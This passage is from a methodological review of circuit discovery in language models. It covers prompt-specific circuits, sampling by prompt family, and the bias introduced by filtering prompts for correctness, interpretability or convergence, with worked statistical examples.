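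*x*_dᵀ Ω *x*_s = Σ (*x*_d · *u*ₖ) σₖ (*v*ₖ · *x*_s)

where *x*_d and *x*_s are the running totals at the two tokens and Ω is a matrix that belongs to the head. The right-hand side splits Ω into pairs of directions, *u*ₖ and *v*ₖ, each with a strength σₖ. Each pair acts as a channel. The score is high when *x*_d points along *u*ₖ and *x*_s points along the matching *v*ₖ. ACC++ uses these channels to trace a circuit backwards:

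1. Run the model once and start with the components that directly raise the logit of the correct answer.
2. Choose one of these heads and a pair of tokens between which it attends.
3. Divide the running total at each token into the outputs of earlier components, and divide each output into channels. Every combination of a component and a channel is a candidate signal.
4. Estimate how much each candidate contributes to the attention, using integrated gradients. Remove candidates from the largest down, recalculating the attention each time, until it falls below a threshold. The removed candidates become edges of the circuit.
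5. Repeat from step 2 for the heads that sent these signals, until none remain.

The removals in step 4 only require recalculating values inside one head, so a single forward pass of the whole model is enough. The resulting circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small average 85 components and 154 edges. They are not directly comparable with circuits from patching, because an edge here explains where a head attends, not how much the output would change without it. ACC++ also does not trace what caused an MLP to send a signal.

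Franco and colleagues generated 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders, and traced those that the model completed correctly. They then grouped the resulting circuits by Jaccard distance (1 minus the Jaccard index), counting two edges as shared only if they also used the same channel.

| Model | Grouping of the circuits |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Two clusters, one for each name order, with no clear subdivision by wording |
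| Pythia-160M | Many smaller clusters that follow the wording, with little sign of name order |
| Gemma-2 2B | A tendency to separate by name order, but no sharp boundary, and several clusters that mix orders and wordings |

Franco and colleagues show the overlap between circuits as heat maps and don't give an average for each pair of clusters. The clusters look least distinct when circuits are compared only by their components, and most distinct when the channels must match as well. In GPT-2 small, head 9.9 (head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero) copies the name to the output for both name orders, but the signals it receives differ greatly between them. When the indirect object comes second, several heads mark it as something like "second item in a parallel pair". When it comes first, the model relies on more general cues about sentence structure. Another language model wrote these descriptions,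 and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive but not conclusive.

An earlier version of *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) claimed that there is "no single circuit for IOI in any model". The revised abstract drops this sentence. The results for Gemma-2 2B show that the model's circuits vary, but not that it has a separate mechanism for each template.

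The number of families also depends on how similarity is measured and how similar two circuits must be to be grouped together. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, split addition problems for Gemma-2 2B into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. He scored the edges for each subtask and grouped subtasks whose edge rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6. This gave about five families, such as problems with equally long operands and problems whose first number is longer. With a cut-off of 0.4, all 64 subtasks formed one family, and as the cut-off approached 1, each subtask became its own family.

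### Why paraphrasing seemed to change so little

Méloux and colleagues obtained a mean Jaccard index of 0.799 when they paraphrased their prompts, whereas groups of templates for subject–verb agreement shared almost no edges. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the prompts for that task because the prompts were so simple, so the two results do not conflict there.

Wu and colleagues did a prompt-by-prompt analysis of only one of the model and task combinations that Méloux and colleagues paraphrased, indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Méloux and colleagues got an index of 0.89 for this combination with paraphrased datasets. At least three things could explain why they found such stable circuits while Wu and colleagues found that the circuits depended on the template.

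Méloux and colleagues compared circuits for whole datasets, not for single prompts. If half the prompts in every dataset use one set of edges and half use another, averaging gives nearly the same circuit for every dataset, even though two prompts from different halves may share no edges.

Franco and colleagues found that circuits in GPT-2 small depend on name order but hardly on wording, so a paraphrase that keeps the name order should leave the circuit mostly unchanged. In Pythia-160M, where circuits depend on wording, the same paraphrase might change the circuit considerably.

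Méloux and colleagues used EAP-IG with its software library's default settings, whereas Wu and colleagues used CEAP and chose the circuit size based on faithfulness.

The published results cannot distinguish between these explanations. A single experiment could do so by varying wording and name order independently, scoring every prompt with the same method, and saving the scores. Researchers could then average the scores within each template and over mixed datasets, and compare the resulting circuits. If circuits from mixed datasets agree at 0.9 while those from single-template datasets do not, averaging explains the stability. If circuits from different wordings agree but those from different name orders do not, the kind of change matters.

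### One circuit per family, or none for the whole task

Franco and colleagues respond to this variation by describing each cluster of prompts separately. They represent each cluster by the circuit with the smallest average distance to the cluster's other circuits. This circuit comes from a real prompt, so it cannot combine edges that no prompt uses together, as an average could.

Wu and colleagues doubt that researchers can find a circuit for a whole task, because a task can be expressed in countless templates and researchers cannot test them all. In the abstract on the conference website, they call a comprehensive circuit "impossible" to find, but in another version of the paper they say only that finding one "may be challenging". The weaker wording fits the evidence better. Unlimited templates do not imply unlimited circuits, and the 30 combinations of wording and name order in GPT-2 small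 formed only two clusters. To support the stronger claim, researchers would have to show that new circuits keep appearing as they add templates. They could plot the number of clusters against the number of templates and check whether the curve levels off.

The effect of changing a template also varies between tasks. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant with EAP-IG and tested it on related variants in up to three models. In 43 of 136 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. Only one of the two circuits did in 86 pairs, and neither did in seven. Both circuits worked in all nine pairs for sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated sequence, but in only three of the 21 pairs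 for indirect object identification.

Some of these failures may be due to sampling noise. Rai and colleagues counted a failure only if the loss of faithfulness exceeded a noise level they estimated by resampling the test prompts. That estimate leaves out the variation from redrawing the prompts used to find the circuit, and this variation can be large.

Wu and colleagues also propose defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. This would help predict where an intervention will work. But it makes "one circuit per task" true by definition, so the open question becomes which prompts belong to the task.

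### Choosing prompt families before prompts

A *prompt family* is a group of prompts that pose the same task and share a template or other structure. Franco and colleagues originally used the term for prompts with similar circuits, but researchers who want to sample from families need to define them before they know the circuits. They can start by listing how prompts for the task might differ.

| Dimension | Example of a change | Evidence that it can matter |
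|---|---|---|
| Sentence frame | "working at" to "commuting to" | Circuits in Pythia-160M group by wording |
| Word order | "Mary and John" to "John and Mary" | Circuits in GPT-2 small group by name order |
| Names | "Mary" to a single letter | Rai and colleagues found some clusters made up mainly of prompts with letters |
| Length | Two-digit to eight-digit numbers | Sun's families of addition problems |
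| Token frequency | Common names to rare ones | Bayat Makou and colleagues compare circuits from different frequency bands |
| Language | English to Spanish | Circuits in a multilingual model group by name order and then by language |

The last row comes from a test by Franco and colleagues on mGPT, with 800 prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. Spanish and Portuguese circuits mixed more than the others. The distance between circuits rose with the grammatical distance between languages (correlation 0.83), but this correlation is based on only six language pairs.

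Researchers should then sample families first and prompts within each family second. Suppose an edge's true average score varies between templates with a standard deviation of *b*, and its score varies between prompts within a template with a standard deviation of *w*. With *F* randomly chosen templates and *n* prompts from each, the standard error of the overall average is

√(*b*²/*F* + *w*²/(*F* × *n*))

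Adding prompts to the same templates reduces only the second term. If *b* = 0.04 and *w* = 0.05, two templates with 750 prompts each give a standard error of 0.028. Spreading the same 1,500 prompts over 15 templates reduces it to 0.010. With only ten prompts per template, or 150 in total, the 15 templates still give 0.011.

In the two-template design, bootstrapping over individual prompts would also underestimate the error, giving roughly 0.0015, about a twentieth of the real figure, because every resample contains the same two templates. Resampling whole templates avoids this if there are enough templates. The formula assumes that the templates are a random sample, which a list written by one researcher rarely is, so the real uncertainty may be larger still.

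### Finding circuits within families before pooling

Researchers should find a circuit for each family before they average across families. The invented scores below show why. A positive score means that the edge supports the behaviour, and each circuit keeps the two edges with the largest absolute scores.

| Edge | Family 1 | Family 2 | Equal mix | 80% family 1, 20% family 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
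| A | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.045 | 0.072 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.045 | 0.018 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| **Circuit** | **A, B** | **A, C** | **D, E** | **A, B** |

The circuit from the equal mix shares no edge with either family's circuit. It leaves out A, the most important edge in both, because A's positive and negative scores cancel. With enough prompts, every resample would give the same wrong circuit, so a stability test would not reveal the problem. An 80/20 mix gives the circuit for family 1, although the model is the same.

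Averaging absolute scores would recover A but hide that it supports the behaviour in one family and works against it in the other. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) measured a similar cancellation within prompts, where an edge's score can have opposite signs at different tokens. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, summing the signed scores across tokens changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, while rankings calculated in the same way on different subsets of the data differed by only 3.9%.

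Haklay and colleagues keep positions separate and match them by role. In Greater-Than prompts, for example, "war" and "Black Plague" both count as the subject, even though one has more tokens. This lets researchers compare templates of different lengths without matching the fifth token of one sentence to an unrelated fifth token in another.

In real data, pooling prompts often combines their circuits instead of producing a different one. Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic prompts equally with prompts that ask which object is in a given box, and kept the top 5% of edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The mixed circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the box task. Circuits found on each task alone scored 0.92 and 0.60 on their own tasks, but the arithmetic circuit scored −0.17 on the box task and the box circuit scored 0.12 on arithmetic. Of the edges in the mixed circuit,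 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic one, 55% only in the box one and 2% in neither. A researcher who saw only the mixed circuit's high faithfulness could easily conclude that the model handles all the prompts with one mechanism.

If the right families are not obvious, researchers can cluster prompts by their edge scores and find a circuit for each cluster, as Rai and colleagues did. They also split the prompts at random into the same number of groups, an important control because any split produces somewhat different circuits. Their clusters separated different tasks perfectly. Within tasks, seven pairs of variants had circuits that failed in both directions. Circuits from the clusters showed a clear division in four of these pairs and a weaker one in a fifth, while circuits from the random groups showed a division in two pairs. For the other pairs, clustering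 was not consistently better than chance. The clusters are therefore best treated as hypotheses to test on new prompts.

### Holding out whole families

Success on new prompts from the same templates is weak evidence that a circuit works on other templates. A random split of a mixed dataset provides only this kind of evidence, because almost every template ends up on both sides of the split. Rai and colleagues found a circuit in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for prompts about the first item in a list. Its faithfulness was 0.93 on new prompts of this kind but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth item.

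To test whether a circuit generalises to new families, researchers can leave each family out in turn:

1. Choose the threshold and find the circuit using only the remaining families.
2. Measure the circuit's faithfulness on the family left out.
3. Find a circuit of the same size on part of that family and test it on the rest. If this circuit also does badly, the problem may be the method or the circuit size, not a difference between families.
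4. Report the result for every family, including the lowest. An average faithfulness of 0.85 could mean 0.85 everywhere, or 0.95 on nine families and −0.05 on the tenth.

What to hold out depends on the claim. To show that a circuit works for new wordings, researchers have to hold out both name orders of a wording together. If "Mary and John were commuting to the station" is in the test set while "John and Mary were commuting to the station" remains in the data used to find the circuit, the test measures only the effect of name order.

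## Keeping only prompts that the model gets right or the method explains

Even when researchers balance their prompt families, an eligibility rule may remove more prompts from one family than from another, leaving an unbalanced set for analysis. The most common rule keeps only the prompts that the model answers correctly. Another rule, often unwritten, keeps only the cases in which the interpretability method gave an understandable explanation.

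### The selection gap

Let *S* be the score of a head or edge on a prompt, and let *K* be 1 if the prompt passes the rule and 0 if it does not. The *selection gap* is the average score over retained prompts minus the average over all candidates, E[*S* | *K* = 1] − E[*S*]. Three steps show what it depends on:

1. *K* is zero for excluded prompts, so E[*SK*] counts only retained ones, and E[*S* | *K* = 1] = E[*SK*] / P(*K* = 1).
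2. Subtracting E[*S*] gives (E[*SK*] − E[*S*] P(*K* = 1)) / P(*K* = 1).
3. P(*K* = 1) equals E[*K*], so the numerator is the covariance of *S* and *K*.

Therefore

selection gap = Cov(*S*, *K*) / P(*K* = 1)

Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, derive the same identity for tests of models' written reasoning. The identity follows from algebra alone, with no assumption about how the model works, and holds for any eligibility rule, including a convergence filter.

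An edge's average score over the retained prompts is higher than its average over the full set if prompts with high scores are more likely to pass the filter, and lower if they are less likely to pass. The two averages are equal when passing is uncorrelated with the score, as when every prompt passes or the edge has the same score on every prompt. The gap can differ between edges, so one filter can raise some averages, lower others and leave the rest unchanged.

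The formula also gives a limit on the damage. If *r* is the retention rate, σ the standard deviation of the score and ρ the correlation between score and retention, then

selection gap = ρ × σ × √((1 − *r*)/*r*)

Since ρ lies between −1 and 1, the gap is at most σ√((1 − *r*)/*r*) in either direction. GPT-2 small gets 99.3% of the standard indirect object prompts right, so dropping the ones it gets wrong can move an edge's average by at most 8% of a standard deviation. The limit rises to 72% at a retention rate of 66%, and to 133% at 36%. Adding prompts reduces the sampling noise around the gap but not the gap itself.

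### Two routes and one filter

In an invented example, a model solves 600 of 1,000 prompts by route A and 400 by route B. A filter keeps 90% of the route A prompts and 30% of the route B prompts, which leaves 660. Head 1 scores 0.8 on route A and 0.1 on route B. Head 2 scores 0 on route A and 0.8 on route B.

| | All 1,000 prompts | 660 retained prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Share that use route A | 60% | 82% |
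| Mean score of head 1 | 0.52 | 0.673 |
| Mean score of head 2 | 0.32 | 0.145 |

For head 1, the covariance is 0.444 − 0.52 × 0.66 = 0.101, and dividing by 0.66 gives the gap of 0.153. The consequence is worse for head 2. If the circuit includes heads with an average score above 0.2, head 2 is in it before filtering but not afterwards, although the model relies on that head for two fifths of the prompts.

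Stability tests would not detect the loss, because head 2's average over the retained prompts is more than four standard errors below the threshold. Testing faithfulness on those prompts would not help much either, since 82% of them use route A. Grouping prompts before filtering, as Rai and colleagues do before averaging, would show how much the share of prompts kept differs between the two routes.

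### Recovering the average over all prompts

The simplest remedy is to score the excluded prompts as well. Researchers can still patch a prompt that the model gets wrong, so they can usually report averages for both the kept and the excluded prompts. They should compare raw changes in the logit difference, because normalised scores become unstable when the clean and contrast runs barely differ.

If the scores are missing but researchers know which group each prompt belongs to, they can weight each retained prompt by the inverse of its group's retention rate. In the example, the 540 retained prompts from route A count as 540/0.9 = 600, and the 120 from route B count as 120/0.3 = 400. This restores the averages of 0.52 and 0.32 exactly because all prompts within a route have the same score. In real data, the weights remove the whole gap only if retention is unrelated to the score within each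 group.

Researchers can calculate bounds on a head's full average even if they know only that the excluded prompts' scores lie between 0 and 1. The retained prompts contribute 0.66 × 0.673 = 0.444 to head 1's full average. The other 34% contribute between 0 and 0.34, so the full average lies between 0.444 and 0.784. For head 2, the bounds are 0.096 and 0.436. The threshold of 0.2 lies between these two bounds, so researchers cannot tell from the retained data whether head 2 belongs to the circuit.

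The width of these bounds is the share of prompts excluded multiplied by the range of possible scores, so the bounds narrow only if fewer prompts are excluded or the range is smaller. The range needs its own justification, because a change in logit difference is not naturally limited to values between 0 and 1.

### Difficulty and collider bias

A correlation between score and retention can have different causes, which need different remedies. Suppose long sentences lower both a head's score and the model's accuracy. A correctness filter then keeps mostly short sentences, and the head's average score rises. Difficulty, here due to sentence length, is a *common cause* of score and retention, so the two are correlated even before filtering. Comparing prompts of equal difficulty removes this part of the correlation.

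*Collider bias* arises when two separate causes each make a case more likely to pass a filter. Filtering then creates an association between them, even if they were unrelated before. *The Directions of Selection Bias* (Jiang and Ding, 2016) describes Berkson's classic example, in which two diseases are independent in the population but associated among hospital patients.

The same thing can happen with prompts. Suppose a head is active on half of 1,000 prompts, and a shortcut, such as copying the first name, is independently available on half. Each makes a correct answer more likely.

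| Type of prompt | Candidates | Answered correctly | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head active, shortcut available | 250 | 96% | 240 |
| Head active, no shortcut | 250 | 88% | 220 |
| Head inactive, shortcut available | 250 | 80% | 200 |
| Head inactive, no shortcut | 250 | 20% | 50 |

The head is active on 50% of all candidate prompts, whether or not the shortcut is available. Among retained prompts, it is active on 55% of those with the shortcut and 81% of those without. Someone who saw only the retained prompts might conclude that the shortcut suppresses the head, although the model has no such connection.

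Jiang and Ding give the exact relation for two yes-or-no variables. The odds ratio among selected cases equals the odds ratio in the population multiplied by

P(both) × P(neither) / (P(first only) × P(second only))

where each P is the probability of selection for cases with that combination of causes. Here the factor is 0.96 × 0.20 / (0.88 × 0.80) = 0.27, so the odds ratio falls from 1 to 0.27. If the causes multiply the probability of selection independently of each other, the factor is 1 and filtering leaves the association unchanged. In Berkson's examples it was above 1, which made the two diseases seem positively associated. The direction of the bias therefore depends on how the causes combine.

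Patching offers some protection against collider bias, because disabling the shortcut on a retained prompt would not change the head's activity. The risk is greater when researchers infer that components are related because they tend to be active together. Analysing every prompt removes the bias, but comparing prompts of equal difficulty does not.

### A measured gap in written reasoning

Pan and Pan measured a selection gap in tests of *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. In that field, "faithfulness" means that the written reasoning reflects the computation behind the answer, which is different from the faithfulness of a circuit. They used arithmetic problems in which later steps depend on earlier ones:

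1. The model solves the original problem, and a program checks the answer.
2. Pan and Pan replace one intermediate result with a new value, for example by stating that step 3 equals 12. The program recalculates the correct final answer.
3. The model solves the edited problem separately. It counts as compliant if it gives the new correct answer.

The program gives the right answer to the edited problem even when the model got the original one wrong. Pan and Pan could therefore compare compliance on all problems with compliance on only those the model had originally answered correctly.

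Their main run tested Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 on 1,000 problems. The model answered 515 of the original problems correctly. It was compliant on 50.7% of all problems but on 58.1% of those 515, a gap of 7.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 10.4). It was both correct and compliant on 299 problems, so the formula gives the same gap, (0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515) / 0.515 = 0.074.

Three other models had gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points in runs of 100 to 300 problems. The intervals for the two smaller gaps include zero. Two more models served as controls. They had answered every valid problem correctly, so their gaps had to be zero.

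Pan and Pan then asked how much of GLM-5.3's gap came from the filter's preference for easier problems. They grouped problems by the number of operations that could be edited. Covariance splits exactly into a part between groups and a part within them:

Cov(*S*, *K*) = covariance of the group averages + average covariance within groups

Differences between groups accounted for 42.8% of the gap, or about 3.1 points. The remaining 4.2 points appeared among problems with the same number of operations. In the two-route example, the whole gap lies between the routes, so weighting removes it. For GLM-5.3, weighting by the number of operations removed only 23–34% of the gap.

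The 42.8% figure is not the causal effect of difficulty. Its bootstrap interval runs from 26.8% to 69.1%, and when Pan and Pan grouped the same answers by how far the edit moved the correct result, the share was 26.6%. The number of operations is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. The model was least accurate on problems with 11 operations, at 30%, yet it complied on 55% of them, compared with 32% of problems with seven operations.

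The experiment measures reasoning traces, not circuits, so the 7.4-point difference can't be used to estimate the likely gap in an edge's score. The result also has a simpler reading. The edit goes into the problem and the model starts again from the beginning, so compliance is close to accuracy on a second, very similar problem. A model that solves one version should do better than average on the other. The study clearly shows that a correctness filter can noticeably shift a measurement, but it gives weaker evidence about whether models use the reasoning they write.

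It also illustrates how a correctness filter keeps cases in which a shortcut gives the right answer and removes those in which it gives a wrong one. Pan and Pan found no shortcut use in the main runs, although their detector could miss a model that copied a correct value without saying so. In a separate small test, they told models to rely on a stated value that was wrong. DeepSeek-v4-pro followed it on all 12 problems that could reveal this and got every one wrong, so a correctness filter would discard all 12. In an earlier test, GLM-5.3 used a stated value on five of 50 problems. All five values happened to be right, and all five cases passed the filter.

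Pan and Pan also reviewed 18 papers to see which cases each analysis covered. Some analyses filtered for correctness and others did not, sometimes within the same paper. Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used only correct reasoning for one benchmark and a balance of correct and incorrect reasoning for another. Other rules resemble correctness filters but select different cases. Tutek and colleagues (2025) kept questions on which a model gave the same answer with and without written reasoning, even if that answer was wrong. Pan and Pan chose the 18 papers to compare the papers' procedures, so the review does not show how common correctness filters are.

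### The case for dropping failed prompts

A model may have no mechanism for a task it cannot do, and it may not use the mechanism it has on a prompt it gets wrong. If the model fails a prompt because it never compared the names, patching that prompt reveals little about how it compares them. Selection can also make a circuit easier to interpret. According to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), researchers usually choose a clearly defined behaviour and assemble a dataset that elicits it, because a mixture of circuits for a vague behaviour is harder to understand.

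This reasoning supports choosing a task that the model can do, but dropping the individual prompts it gets wrong goes further. At 60% accuracy, this removes 40% of the prompts, and the ones kept may differ from the ones dropped in many ways besides whether the model got them right.

A correct answer does not guarantee that the model used the mechanism, either. Suppose a model must choose between two names, and it uses the mechanism successfully on 60% of prompts and guesses on the other 40%. Half of the guesses are right, so 80% of prompts pass the filter, and a quarter of those are guesses. Requiring a wide margin between the two names would remove many guesses, but it would also exclude prompts on which the mechanism works weakly.

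A correctness filter therefore supports a claim such as "when GPT-2 small completes these sentences correctly, it does so by this process", but not claims about how often the model uses the process or why it fails. Researchers also need to use the same filter for all the results they compare. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how language models close brackets in code, dropped prompts that a model got wrong but relaxed this rule wherever it would have left no prompts. This allowed a comparison across all the models and subtasks, but some circuits then describe successes while others describe a wider set of cases. Relaxing the rule also affected the faithfulness measure, which had a lower limit of −1 only where the prompts met the original rule.

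The study's main conclusion is that errors occur when faulty mechanisms overshadow sound ones. This also complicates the argument that failed prompts lack the mechanism. If the conclusion is right, the sound mechanism may be active on a failed prompt but outweighed by a stronger signal, and a correctness filter would remove the evidence of this competition.

### What circuits leave out about errors

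A direct way to test a circuit's limits is to compare it with the model separately on prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) did this for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, using the manual circuit from Wang and colleagues and three kinds of automatically discovered circuit. When they replaced everything outside each circuit with average activations, the circuits chose the same name as the model on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong.

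The manual circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduced just 15.2% of the model's errors. The test allowed only two answers, so the circuit gave the correct name on the other 84.8%. It explains how GPT-2 small can find the indirect object, but for most of the errors it omits whatever led the model to the wrong name.

A circuit can fail to explain a model's errors even when the failed prompts are kept in the dataset. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, errors made up 38.4% of the examples that Zhang and colleagues used to find circuits for the model Gemma-2 2B. A circuit with 1% of the edges matched 80.3% of the model's correct choices but only 54.4% of its wrong ones. In a separate experiment on indirect object identification, they gave errors half of the total weight during discovery. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on errors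 and fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on correct answers.

Some of the difference arises because models often make errors when two answers are almost tied, and any small inaccuracy in the circuit can then change the choice. To check this, Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers on which the model's top two options were equally close. For one circuit in Llama-3.1 8B on ARC-Challenge, this matching lowered agreement on correct answers from 80.0% to 46.7%, below the 54.9% for errors. Close decisions seem to have been the main problem there, but for indirect object identification, circuits still did worse on errors after the matching.

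Zhang and colleagues then searched for missing attention heads, at particular positions in the sentence, that would improve the manual circuit's agreement with the model on errors without much loss elsewhere. The extended circuit adds 63 combinations of head and position. They tested it on 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong. The original circuit reproduced 32 of these errors and the extended one 169, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. Random extensions of the same size did worse. On one prompt, the added heads changed which name the name-copying heads attended to, and the circuit then gave the model's wrong answer, "Courtney", instead of "Sara".

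These 225 errors are less than 1% of the prompts, so the formula for the selection gap correctly predicts that dropping them would hardly affect any average. But they contain most of the evidence about those 63 additions. A small gap means that the filter has not distorted the average, but the excluded prompts may still involve other components.

A model can produce wrong answers through the same edges it uses for correct ones. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) examines a model whose answer depends on the format of the prompt. The circuits for correct and incorrect answers shared all of their primary edges but differed in individual neurons. One neuron was five times as active for the correct answer, and another was four times as active for the incorrect one. Comparing only the edges would have suggested that dropping the wrong answers made no difference to the mechanism found.

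### Keeping the cases that the method explains

Researchers can also keep only the cases where the analysis produces something they understand. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model the company released in 2024. The method replaces the model's MLPs with an approximation made of 30 million *features*, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. It traces how active features influence one another on a single prompt and draws the result as an *attribution graph*. The researchers remove minor connections, group related features by hand and test the resulting hypothesis by changing those features in the original model.

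Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that the published examples come from these successes and are a biased sample, shaped by the limits of their tools.

Here *K* is 1 when readers find a graph satisfactory. This rule has no fixed threshold, unlike a correctness filter, so another team could not apply it in exactly the same way. The excluded cases are also much harder to score, because the method did not produce a usable explanation for them. With a retention rate of 25%, even if every satisfactory graph showed the model reasoning in several steps, the share of all prompts on which it does so could be anywhere from 25% to 100%.

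The method's success probably also depends on the mechanism. The method takes the model's attention patterns as given and does not explain why a head attends to a particular word. Mechanisms that depend mainly on where heads attend are therefore less likely to yield a satisfying graph, and may be rarer among the published examples than in the model.

The work on poetry shows how difficult the excluded cases are to interpret. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. They say that in the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or their features may not have captured the planned words. The model may therefore have planned in about half of the poems or in considerably more.

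In a critique of mechanistic interpretability work in AI safety, Casper objects to papers that present selected favourable examples without rigorous evaluation or any correction for the number of hypotheses tried. A large network contains many neurons and subnetworks to choose from, and some may look meaningful by chance. If each of 20 independent candidates had a 5% chance of doing so, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. Casper also argues that rewarding the best examples encourages researchers to develop methods that work well in the best case, when safety depends on the average or worst case.

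Casper extends the criticism to the choice of task. Suppose a prompt says that Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, and the model must complete who Bob gives roller skates to. The procedure that Wang and colleagues inferred would remove the repeated names and leave "Alice", but Casper reports that GPT-2 small correctly gives "Charlie".

Lindsey and colleagues defend their examples as *existence proofs*, evidence that a mechanism operates in a particular context. Failures on other prompts matter much less for such a claim. Their graph for "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" suggested that the model first identifies Texas and then its capital. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This is good evidence for an intermediate step on this prompt, even if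 many other prompts gave unreadable graphs. Similarly, Casper's roller-skate sentence shows that the three-step procedure is not GPT-2 small's only way of finding an indirect object, but it does not show that the model doesn't use the procedure on the original sentences.

The defence depends on when the selection happens. If researchers choose a case because its graph is readable and then test it by intervention, the test can still fail, so a success is informative. If they try many interventions and publish only those that work, the sample again includes accidental successes. Lindsey and colleagues say they labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of interventions, and tried to run the validation experiments only after choosing the cases. This answers much of the objection about accidental findings, though a count of failed interventions would answer it better.

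Examples can show that a mechanism exists but not how common it is. Lindsey and colleagues write that parallel mechanisms are "the rule, not the exception", since almost every prompt they investigated showed several pathways, but that conclusion depends on which prompts they tried and which graphs they could read. Claims that something is absent depend on the same choices and limits. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that finding no dangerous reasoning in a model would be only very modest evidence of safety, because there is a significant chance that their method would have missed it.

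## Keeping only cases that converge

A convergence filter requires a quantity that can stop changing but, unlike a correctness filter, it doesn't require a known right answer. Researchers can therefore also apply it to open-ended text, single tokens and the scores their own methods produce. But "convergence" has no standard meaning in this research. At least four quantities can settle, and one may still be changing after another has settled.

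| What settles | Over what | Example of a threshold | Cases dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal states or behaviour | Repeated runs of the same prompt | Average similarity above 0.95 at step 4 | Prompts whose runs diverge |
| The predicted token | The layers of one forward pass | Same top prediction from 75% of the depth onwards | Tokens that the model decides late |
| The internal state | Repetitions of the same layers | Change below 2% at every later step | Tokens that settle late, oscillate or drift |
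| An edge's estimated score | Steps of the approximation | Change below 0.05 when the steps double | Edges with abrupt effects |

### Agreement between repeated runs

Language models usually pick each token at random according to the predicted probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different outputs. Researchers can run a prompt several times and keep it only if the outputs agree.

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, studied this kind of agreement in *agents*, language models that work through a task in steps and use tools along the way. They gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 100 questions that it had to research with a search tool, and ran each question ten times. They then compared two measurements:

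1. At the end of step 4, they recorded the model's hidden state (the running total at one token) at layer 40 of 80. They calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of runs, which is 1 when two states point in the same direction, and averaged the results.
2. After the runs had finished, they divided the standard deviation of the number of steps by its mean. A low value means that the runs had similar lengths.

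The correlation between the two was −0.348 (95% confidence interval −0.51 to −0.16), so questions with more similar states at step 4 also had runs of more similar length. Mehta and Datta found this step and layer by scanning 55 combinations, but the result held after correction for the search. The correlation was also negative in two other models and on a second set of questions, although the layer and step where it was strongest varied.

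Much of the association arises because runs that retrieve the same documents give the model the same text to read, which makes both its hidden states and its behaviour more alike. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted variation in run length better (−0.63) than hidden-state similarity did, and controlling for it left no significant association. A filter on hidden-state similarity would therefore tend to keep questions whose searches return the same documents. The association was also confined to easy questions, with a correlation of −0.57, compared with −0.02 for hard ones.

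Agreement did not indicate correctness either. Average similarity was 0.903 for the 62 questions the model answered correctly in at least 80% of runs, and 0.932 for 21 questions on which it was usually wrong but mostly gave the same answer. The difference is not statistically significant, but there is no reason here to expect a similarity threshold to remove confident errors.

Even adding neutral text can affect which cases pass. When Mehta and Datta added meaningless filler to every run after step 3, average similarity rose from 0.922 to 0.979, while run lengths became, if anything, slightly more variable. With a threshold of 0.95, a question with average similarity would fail without the filler and pass with it. Sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, also affects which cases pass. At a temperature of zero, all runs are identical, so every question would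 pass.

Mehta and Datta did not exclude questions because of disagreement, but two of their other choices show how much case selection can matter. Six hard questions had too few runs that reached step 4 to be included in the main analysis. Accuracy on these questions was similar to accuracy on the others, but their run lengths varied less because short runs have little room to vary. Requiring enough runs to reach step 4 was meant only to make the measurement possible, but it removed some of the most stable cases.

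The other choice was which questions to use when testing a classifier that predicted from the similarity at layer 40 whether a question's runs would be stable. Mehta and Datta first tested it on only the most and least stable fifths of the questions, where it ranked a stable question above an unstable one 93% of the time. When they instead divided all the questions at the median, this fell to 55%, barely above chance. Questions in the middle are harder to classify, but someone who saw only the first figure would greatly overestimate how well the measure works for this model. For Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, the figures were 87% and 86%, so leaving out the middle made almost no difference.

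### Predictions that settle across layers

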